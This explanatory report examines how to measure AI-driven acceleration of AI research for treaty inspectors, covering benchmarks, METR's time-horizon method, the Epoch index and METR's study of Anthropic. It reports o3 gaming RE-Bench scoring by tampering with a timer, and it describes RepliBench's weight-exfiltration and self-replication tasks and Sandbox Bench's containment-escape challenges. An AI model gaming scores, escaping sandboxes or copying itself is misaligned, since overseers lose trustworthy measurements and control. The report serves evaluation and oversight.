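Computing power for experiments is the most serious candidate for a bottleneck. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so abundant labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. OpenAI's use of its chips fits this view. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10 percent of its research computing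 in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments.

The gain in research output depends on how far labour can replace computing power, which economists describe with an elasticity of substitution. Suppose the two start out equally important, and labour rises tenfold while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 1, which is the square-root case, research output rises 3.2 times. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises 1.8 times, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it. With an elasticity of 0, it does not rise.

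Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity is close to 0. They had little data on computing power and wages, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. A proper test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper test that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

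People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This argument holds if small experiments predict what happens in large models, but it is much weaker if researchers have to test a method at full scale before they can trust it.

If AI labour caused most of the doubling in overall progress at Anthropic, that is also evidence against the stricter versions of the compute objection. With compute growth unchanged, overall progress can double only if algorithms improve at least 2.5 times as fast (for an *s* of a third or more), but an elasticity of 0.5 would cap that speed-up at 2. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.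 But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this. A constraint could also start to limit progress at a hundredfold uplift even if it doesn't at tenfold.

Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. Developers could make some gains only once, such as removing duplicate text from their training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Estimates of *r* already include this effect because they compare past gains with the effort behind them, but they would be misleading if the remaining gains were of a different kind. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if software already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, no researcher, human or AI, can make it more than twice as fast. They also expect growth to come in spurts. If training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the computing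 power, and AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling until AI learns to improve the other.

Tasks that are hard to automate also limit the speedup. If AI does 90 percent of research work instantly and people do the other 10 percent at their old speed, research goes ten times as fast. A tenfold uplift therefore means that AI already helps with nearly everything. The usual reply is that the human share keeps shrinking. Tadepalli estimates that AI takes over about 60 percent of the remaining human work each time the length of tasks that models can complete doubles. That would cut the human share from 10 percent to 4 percent and raise the maximum speedup from ten to twenty-five times. The estimate assumes that longer tasks are harder to automate, but choosing which line of research to pursue may take an experienced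 scientist only an afternoon and still be automated later than a month of routine programming.

### Why experts still disagree

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, brought researchers, forecasters and policy experts together to discuss these questions behind closed doors. Toner and colleagues published the findings in January 2026. They describe four pictures of the future that participants had in mind, often without noticing that others had a different one:

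- AI takes over a growing share of the work, and the gains compound until research runs a thousand times as fast (explosion);
- AI takes over a growing share of the work, but each improvement buys too little to keep the process going (fizzle);
- some tasks never yield to AI, and overall progress can go no faster than people can do them (Amdahl's law, after a rule about bottlenecks in computing);
- people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so progress may be very fast but people remain central to it (expanding pie).

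Participants with strong opinions mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or an early plateau. Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence might not bring the two camps together, because each could explain away what the other found persuasive. For example, models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. The camp expecting a plateau saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other blamed clumsy software that would soon be fixed. The camps could likewise interpret rapid automation of coding as a step towards automating everything or as quick completion of only the easy part.

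This is a worse problem for a treaty than ordinary uncertainty, because two governments could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a rival's project was six months from superintelligence or about to stall. Workshop participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that this justified preparing now.

Participants also disagreed about whether skill at AI research would quickly carry over to other work. Some thought an AI that excels at AI research might need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could design weapons or run a factory, which would delay the effects of the acceleration outside the laboratory. Others thought it self-evident that such a system would quickly become good at most other things.

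METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, how likely a threefold acceleration was. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among the specialists and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

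The two groups came closer when the organizers told them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, with medians of 20.5 and 18 percent. Supposing success on day-long research tasks hardly changed either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected it by 2027. Success on month-long projects may therefore be a useful threshold, since both groups might accept it as evidence. They still disagreed about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters put the chance of each below 0.5 percent, while the specialists put it above 18 percent. Supposing a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.

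The pilot had eighteen participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so it shows little more than where people disagreed in August 2025. Opinion has since moved towards faster timelines. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a debate on November 27, 2026, in which Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Both thought civilization needed a plan either way.

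### Warning time

The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate before AI contributed much to research. It determines how long a given amount of progress takes. Suppose a state that crosses a treaty's cut-off still needs two years of progress at the old pace to gain a usable advantage. With an acceleration factor of 2, its rival has one year to respond. With a factor of 10, the rival has 73 days. Under the imaginary treaty's test schedule, a rival that learned of the crossing on day 67 would have six days left.

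That calculation holds the factor constant. If the loop is speeding up, each doubling takes less time than the last. With an *r* of 2, a cut-off set five doublings before the danger point gives three months' warning, and one set ten doublings before it gives twenty months. Inspectors who waited for unmistakable evidence would therefore lose most of their time. With an *r* of 0.8 they could wait for years, but nobody can yet tell which case applies.

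Forecasts of automated AI research change too quickly to be a dependable substitute for inspection. In August 2026, the member of Lifland's team who expected the fastest progress gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform the best human research teams before 2029. Less than three months later, mainly because of METR's report, the whole team expected this to happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had a similar change of mind over about three months and now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. These forecasts may prove wrong, but a treaty organization that needed a year to hire inspectors could not have kept up with them.

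A rival government might not see any of this from outside. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which an enormous acceleration happens in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating in the world. The company would need no new buildings and might need no new chips. A cut-off would therefore have to apply while people still do part of the research to leave a useful amount of time, and inspectors would have to look for it inside the company.

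## What do tests of research engineering and autonomy measure?

Inspectors looking for automated research at an AI company could start with existing tests. Most of these cover research engineering, the practical side of AI research, which includes writing training code, finding faults in experiments and making programs run faster. An AI agent receives a task, a computer and a deadline, and a program usually scores the result. The tests mostly leave out another part of research, choosing a question worth asking, because no program can score that choice quickly.

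### The first benchmarks

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, has seven open-ended engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program that runs on a graphics chip, or predicting from small training runs which settings will suit a large one. The starting code scores 0, a good solution that METR prepared scores 1, and better work can score above 1. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. When both had two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

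The agents made quick gains and then stalled, while the experts kept improving, so which group did better at these jobs depended on the time allowed. A high score with a two-hour limit was evidence that AI could help with short engineering tasks, but only weak evidence that it could complete a week-long project.

METR later added the seven jobs to the larger suite behind its time-horizon estimates. By mid-2025, it had found that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the automatic scoring in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs, for instance by interfering with the timer that measured how fast its code ran. METR reviews the runs and counts such successes as failures, which works as long as the reviewers recognize the exploit.

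OpenAI's MLE-bench, from October 2024, uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The contest leaderboards provide a free human baseline. In the first results, an agent running OpenAI's o1-preview scored well enough for at least a bronze medal in about 17 percent of the contests.

Old contests are prone to contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers. Winning Kaggle solutions, for example, are often online. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes *MLE-Bench Revised*, which keeps the most informative of the old problems and replaces the rest with contests from 2025 and 2026, for a total of 72. The new contests include the Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. OpenAI considers this version more informative than the original but also closer to saturation,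 the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them.

The revision also changed how OpenAI ranks solutions. OpenAI now compares each new solution with a set of strong solutions that AI agents produced using extra computing power. This makes it possible to compare models that beat most human contestants. But a model at the 50th percentile is now in the middle of a set of AI solutions, so its percentile can't be used to tell how it compares with a person.

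PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, is closer to research. The agent has to reproduce the results of 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference and write all the code itself. OpenAI divided the work into 8,316 small requirements with help from the researchers who wrote the papers, and a language model checks whether the agent met each one. The best agent at the time, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 percent. On three of the papers, people with doctoral-level training in machine learning reached about 41 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with about 27 percent for o1.

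A high PaperBench score would show that an agent can carry out a research plan from a written description, which is much of what a junior research engineer does. But the agent knows that somebody has already obtained the result, whereas a researcher with a new idea may spend a month finding out that it doesn't work. The set of papers is also fixed, so later models may have trained on them and on discussions of them. OpenAI forbids agents to consult the authors' own code, which removes the simplest shortcut. Replacing the papers would help more, but each new one needs a detailed marking scheme that takes days of expert work.

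### OpenAI's tests of self-improvement

OpenAI did not include PaperBench among the five tests it used in September 2026 to judge whether GPT-6 Astra could help improve AI systems. It had also dropped Monorepo-Bench and OPQA. Monorepo-Bench was nearing saturation. OPQA consisted of problems that had once delayed OpenAI's own projects, and a review found that some of them were impossible to solve under test conditions. If 4 of 20 problems are impossible, a perfect model scores 80 percent, and a tester who doesn't know about the impossible problems will conclude that the model can still improve.

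| Test | Job | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and resolve 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments | Share of faults resolved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | Correct results, and speed against a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one chip | Share of the baseline's training time saved |
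| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a raw model at a set skill in five hours on one chip | Share of the gap to a professionally tuned version closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning contest problems | Rank among strong AI solutions |

Of the five tests, the debugging test is closest to daily work in a laboratory. Experienced OpenAI researchers needed hours to days to fix each fault. The test also includes six auditing tasks, in which a model must rediscover misbehaviour in old experiments without a hint about what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 percent, which corresponds to 32 of 41 tasks. With so few tasks, chance alone gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 63 to 88 percent. OpenAI put the result below its "indicative threshold" for the High level of self-improvement ability. It expects debugging to be an early sign of wider research skill because debugging requires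 searching through a lot of information but not building anything new.

Using private faults protects a test well against contamination from the public internet. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also worried about contamination in hacking tests and built a new one from recently disclosed flaws. But the researchers' fixes for the private faults are presumably recorded in OpenAI's own code and messages. A rival's inspector would want to know whether any of that material had been used in training, and OpenAI would have to open its training data to prove that it hadn't.

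The NanoGPT test scores an agent by the percentage it cuts from the time the baseline takes to train a small model. If the baseline takes 100 minutes and the agent's version takes 60, the score is (100 − 60) ÷ 100, or 40 percent. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. A ten-point gain represents a much larger speedup at high scores than at low ones. Moving from 10 to 20 percent raises the speed from 1.1 times the baseline to 1.25 times, while moving from 80 to 90 percent raises it from five times to ten.

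PostTrainBench Lite caps an agent's score at the level of professional tuning. It pairs three raw models with four skills (competition mathematics, school mathematics, programming and the use of software tools). Suppose a raw model gets 20 percent on one of these skills and the professionally tuned version gets 60. An agent that brings the raw model to 50 percent earns 0.75, and one that brings it to 60 or 80 percent earns 1. Once agents regularly match the professionals, the test can't measure any further improvement, though that improvement would matter most to a rival state. A language model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives those attempts 0.

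GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at small-scale training. But OpenAI warned that this NanoGPT result does not show that the model can plan and run training at the scale of OpenAI's leading models. A large run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and some faults appear only at that size. No automatic test reproduces a run of that size, because each attempt would cost as much as a real one.

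OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, eleven weeks after the GPT-6 card. It separates the evaluations used to assess the High level of self-improvement from others that are only informative. OpenAI assessed two models in the card and concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold but GPT-6.2 Sol does not (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level helps research as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, Critical, means fully automated AI research. The result suggests that AI now does a large amount of useful engineering at OpenAI, but it does not show how far AI is from doing research alone.

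This is the closest a company has come to applying an inspection threshold to automated research. One model fell on each side of the threshold, so it does distinguish between systems. Flagship models can also cross it quickly. Under a treaty that required tests every 90 days, inspectors could have missed the change until after the release. GPT-6.2 Astra is described only as the first High-level model that OpenAI has deployed externally, which doesn't rule out an earlier one that OpenAI kept for its own use.

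### Copying itself and staying alive

Autonomy tests measure whether a model can keep working without people. The extreme case is self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running. The UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench in April 2025 to test the parts of this process. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copies running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. It had trouble passing identity checks at cloud providers and setting up copies that would last. By December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on tests of this kind had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent.

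Scores on separate steps can overstate or understate a model's ability to complete the whole task. If replication takes four steps and a model succeeds at each one 80 percent of the time, it completes all four in 41 percent of attempts. A model that detects its failures and tries again may do much better, but one that sets off an alarm at the first failure may get no second attempt. Only an end-to-end test would show how often a model completes the whole task, and running one outside a sealed environment would be reckless.

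Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, covers the first obstacle, getting out of a contained environment. Its 22 challenges are built around software similar to what OpenAI uses to confine its models. GPT-6 Astra solved 10 of them, up from one for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these layers alone. Such results are more relevant to loss of control than to dominance. A government laboratory that wanted a research workforce would supply the chips itself, so its model would not need to rent a server under a false name. A low replication score is therefore not evidence that humans still do the research.

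### How METR calculates a time horizon

Each of these tests has its own scale, so scores on different tests cannot be compared. METR's time horizon instead uses a familiar unit, the time a person takes to do a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent.

METR first times people with suitable skills on each task, under conditions close to the agent's. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If nobody has completed a task while being timed, METR's staff estimate its length. The tasks cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people anywhere from seconds to days. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR records every success and failure.

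The next step fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100 percent on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task, the model's probability of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

The number *h* is the 50 percent horizon, because *P* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The number *β* sets how steeply the probability of success falls each time the task length doubles. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

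Take an imaginary model that attempts 90 tasks once each.

| Time a person needs | Tasks | Solved | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 | 28 | 93% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 30 | 24 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 20 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10 | 2 | 20% | 20% |

The curve in the last column has a 50 percent horizon, *h*, of 4 hours and a *β* of 0.69. With that *β*, the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles, and the formula reduces to *P* = *h* / (*h* + *t*). The 80 percent horizon is 1 hour, the length at which *P* equals 0.8, or a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Real models have shown a similar ratio. METR's first estimates, in March 2025, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50 percent horizon of about 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes.

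Whether the 50 percent or the 80 percent figure matters more depends on the work. A laboratory that can easily check results can run an agent ten times and keep the run that works, so for much of AI engineering even the 50 percent figure may understate how useful the agent is. But 80 percent is too lenient a standard for work where a hidden mistake would spoil a month of training.

METR (2026) stresses that a horizon is the amount of human labour, performed one step after another, that an AI can replace with a 50 percent success rate, not the length of time the AI can work independently. People often confuse the two, but the AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

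The unit also depends on whom METR times. On a set of tasks from METR's own codebase, staff who knew the code were roughly ten times as fast as the outside engineers METR had hired. Using staff times would shorten the measured length of every task, and therefore every model's horizon, by the same factor, with no change in the models. A treaty clause with a cut-off of "40 hours" would have to specify whether those hours are for people who know the code or for outside engineers.

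### Running out of long tasks

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50 percent horizon at no less than 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were at the long end of the range of task lengths, and attributes the upper limit to the measurement rather than the model. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

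Horizons are harder to estimate for strong models. The imaginary model failed 26 of its 90 tasks. If the steepness of the curve stays the same, two more failures would lower its horizon from about 4 hours to 3.4, and two fewer would raise it to 4.6. A much stronger model that failed only four of the same tasks would have an estimated horizon of about 60 hours, although the longest task takes 16. Two more failures would lower that estimate to 37 hours, two fewer would raise it to about 130, and no failures at all would make it infinite.

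METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping: it draws many random samples from its own tasks and results and repeats the fit on each one. Samples with more of the difficult tasks give shorter horizons than samples with few. Because the set includes only a handful of the longest tasks, the samples differ a great deal, and the intervals are wide. METR means these wide intervals to be taken seriously, and quoting "16 hours" without the interval leaves out much of the result.

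Other evidence suggests that the true figure for Mythos Preview may be much higher than 16 hours. Anthropic's system card reports that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take a human expert more than 40 hours, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* infers from this that the model's 50 percent horizon probably exceeds 40 hours. But three tasks are weak evidence, because two successes in three are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10 percent to 99 percent, even if the tasks are typical of such work.

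Building and timing more long tasks should get exponentially harder as the tasks get longer, according to a participant in the discussion under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, who says that several researcher-years went into an incomplete set of human timings for METR's existing tasks. To time five people on a month-long task, a tester has to employ five skilled engineers for a month, and some of them will fail. Two governments could afford that, since even a thousand engineer-months would cost little compared with one large data centre. But the engineers would need to keep the tasks secret, and the models might have advanced by the time they finished.

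Tests also become less valid as tasks get longer. The same participant notes that most jobs that take people more than 16 hours are not self-contained. An engineer on a three-week project might ask colleagues what they meant, wait for a shared machine, and learn in the second week that the goal has changed. Testers can remove all this to make the task fair and repeatable, but it then resembles the real job less closely. If they leave it in, they have to decide who plays the colleagues and how to mark the result.

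### Tidy tasks and automatic marks

Even short tasks suffer from this to some degree. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and most have a result that a program can check. Much laboratory work has neither. In August 2025 METR researchers studied what automatic marking misses by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the passing code they reviewed was good enough to add to the project as it stood. It lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was badly written.

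Defenders of the time horizon can reasonably point to METR's 2025 study, which rated tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at about the same rate as on the tidy ones. If that still holds, a tidy test exaggerates what a model can do today but gives a fair picture of the trend. A treaty could allow for a constant gap by moving its cut-off. Later models may also correct the faults in code quality, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model.

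The answer is less convincing for research judgement than for documentation. Nobody has shown that skill at choosing experiments improves as fast as skill at carrying them out. A long time horizon is evidence that AI could take over large, well-specified pieces of research engineering. It supports a forecast of full automation only if the rest of research consists of similar pieces, or if people can specify and check the pieces quickly enough to barely slow the work.

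### Merging benchmarks into one scale

To address the shortage of hard tasks, the research organization Epoch AI instead combines results from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the models have taken only a minority of the tests. As old benchmarks saturate, harder ones can replace them on the same scale.

The method comes from item response theory, the mathematics behind many school and intelligence tests. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which sets how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

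score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *σ* is the logistic curve again. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, and one two units above scores 88 percent.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. Suppose model A scores 88 percent on an easy benchmark and 27 percent on a hard one, and both have a slope of 1. A's capability is then two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is three units more difficult. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 73 percent. That places B one unit above the hard benchmark and two units above A, and the formula predicts that B would score 98 percent on the easy one. Epoch's software does this for all the models and benchmarks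 at once, looking for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores.

The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions. Epoch first scored GPT-5's capability at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale. A score of 165 therefore doesn't mean that a model is 10 percent more capable than GPT-5.

The index is useful to inspectors because it draws on many tests, so one contaminated benchmark can't move it far. Mowshowitz lists a version called the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index among the contents of the GPT-6.2 card. The index measures a general tendency to score well, mostly on mathematics, programming and reasoning. A high value suggests that a model is more likely to succeed at AI research, but the index doesn't test this. It is better suited to identifying projects that deserve a closer look, or models that have jumped ahead of their predecessors.

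### Scales without equal units

A deeper objection to all these scales is that nobody has shown their units to be equal. A difference of ten degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer. Without equal units for AI capability, nobody can say whether the step from one model to the next was larger or smaller than the step before. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made the same objection to tests of human ability, whose units are usually assumed, but not shown, to be equal.

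The argument concerns the link between a test score and the trait the test is supposed to measure, and the link between that trait and whatever people care about. Both links can be imprecise and still preserve order. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics. But it would be absurd to say that the first is 50 percent better, because both links would have to be almost exact for that to follow.

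The Epoch index makes this assumption by using a logistic curve. On every benchmark, a rise from 50 to 73 percent counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73 to 88, though the size of that gain depends on the benchmark's slope. Other curves would fit the scores about as well but give different distances between AI models. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the scores would determine little more than the order of the AI models.

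Time horizons are measured in a constant unit, but equal amounts of time need not be equal amounts of ability. METR's later estimates put Claude Opus 4.5 at just under five hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about twelve. If ability grew in proportion to hours, that one update would have added more ability than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. A logarithmic scale, on which each doubling counts as one step, makes the update about 1.3 steps, which is easier to accept. On that scale, the exponential growth of time horizons becomes a nearly straight line.

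The straight line closely tracks the plain share of tasks solved. In METR's suite, each extra 6 percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. One explanation is that the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets more difficult, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential gains in hours. Another is that time may be the right measure of progress, since employers pay for labour by the hour and a model that replaces twice the hours is worth about twice as much. Both readings fit the same data but imply very different rates of AI improvement.

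The mix of tests can also distort the trend. Progress seemed to speed up in 2024 on both the Epoch index and the time horizon. That year also brought many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to train models to reason at length. Benchmarks released since then separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite has a similar change, from very short software actions to longer jobs. A constant rate of improvement would look like an acceleration on both scales as models crossed from one kind of test to the other, so the agreement between them may not be independent confirmation. The acceleration may still be real, since training models to reason probably did improve them faster.

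Doing better on short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. If one edits the results so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its estimate falls by about a quarter. Removing those failures makes the fitted curve steeper, so it drops to 50 percent at a shorter task length. Inspectors could avoid this by leaving out the short tasks, which provide no information about a frontier model anyway.

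Unequal units matter less for a cut-off. A treaty can require a declaration at 60 percent of the tasks as long as the systems above that line are more capable, in the relevant way, than those below it. As with an examination pass mark, the step from 50 to 60 percent need not equal the step from 60 to 70. But even the order of the systems is not guaranteed. If one country's model is stronger at coding and the other's at mathematics, negotiators would notice that their ranking on a combined index depends on how many tests of each kind it includes.

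The drafters need a scale on which a year's progress has a definite size if they are to estimate warning time, for example by saying that a system at the cut-off is two years of progress from a dangerous one. Cunningham and colleagues relied on such a scale when they estimated the research gain from each point on the Epoch index. If points near the top represent larger gains than points lower down, the self-sustaining loop they looked for could begin sooner than their figures imply, or later if the gains are smaller. No benchmark can show which is true, because the answer depends on the pace of research, which somebody would have to measure where the research happens.

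## How is the real speed-up of AI research measured inside companies?

METR, which devised the time horizon, has made the closest study so far of how fast research moves inside an AI company. In an assessment of Anthropic published on November 5, 2026, it concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in research labour starts from that figure. The assessment also shows how much an outsider can learn about the pace of research when a company cooperates.

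### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also reviewed Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up and its forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

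*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not test the unreleased models and had not asked to. That is reasonable for a voluntary study, but a treaty inspector would have to repeat at least some of the tests, because a project's staff could record low scores to make the project look slow.

One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

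METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. METR also noted that it might lose access in future if it criticized a company's redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A treaty would have to give inspectors the right to make such a check. It would also have to give them the right to stay on site, because eleven weeks is longer than the 60 days between tests in the imaginary treaty.

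### A ratio of two slopes

The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A ratio of two slopes is sensitive to errors in individual scores. Suppose a hypothetical company's best model scores 100 in March 2024 and 115 in October 2025, nineteen months later, which is about 9.5 points a year. Twelve months after that, its best model scores 133. The later rate is 18 points a year, so the acceleration factor is 1.9. Now suppose testers elicited the October 2025 model poorly and it should have scored 118. The earlier rate rises to 11.4 points a year, the later one falls to 15, and the factor drops to 1.3. METR had more than three models, so one wrong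 score would change its result less, but an error near the date where the two periods meet pushes the slopes in opposite directions.

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This wider range, whose lower end would mean almost no acceleration, is therefore a better guide to what the benchmark scores alone can establish.

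The factor falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offered two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A third possibility is that Anthropic sped up more than the others. The difference matters for a treaty because only the third explanation would mean that one project was getting further ahead of the others.

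The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. A lasting increase in pace would give a company a growing lead rather than the fixed head start it gets from a single jump. The newer internal models made a lasting increase more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. An intelligence agency that tracked only public releases could have missed the change.

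Most of the METR team settled on a factor of about two, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. They based this estimate on the index and other evidence, some of which they could not publish. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how it relates to broader real-world ability. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

### How much of it comes from AI

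A company can speed up because it hires well, buys more chips or has a run of good ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change at Anthropic. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. METR described that share as a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls it tentative. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

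If the pace of research rose by a factor of 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

Training compute is only part of a company's computing power, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments as well, and that counting those chips cuts AI's share below half. The argument uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

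labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Suppose AI raises effective labour fourfold and the company also provides four times the research compute. The extra labour multiplies progress by about 2.1 and the extra compute multiplies it by about 1.9, for a combined factor of four. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent to AI.

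Anthropic's chip-allocation logs would show whether research compute grew in step with the uplift. Even then, dividing the speed-up between AI labour and extra chips is partly an accounting choice, because the company may have bought the chips only because AI had made them more useful. A rival that wants to know how much warning time it has needs the overall pace, whatever the cause. The cause matters for forecasting, because AI labour may keep multiplying as models improve, while a company has to buy more chips, and those purchases leave traces.

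METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers reported early signs that this might change soon.

### The line Anthropic set for itself

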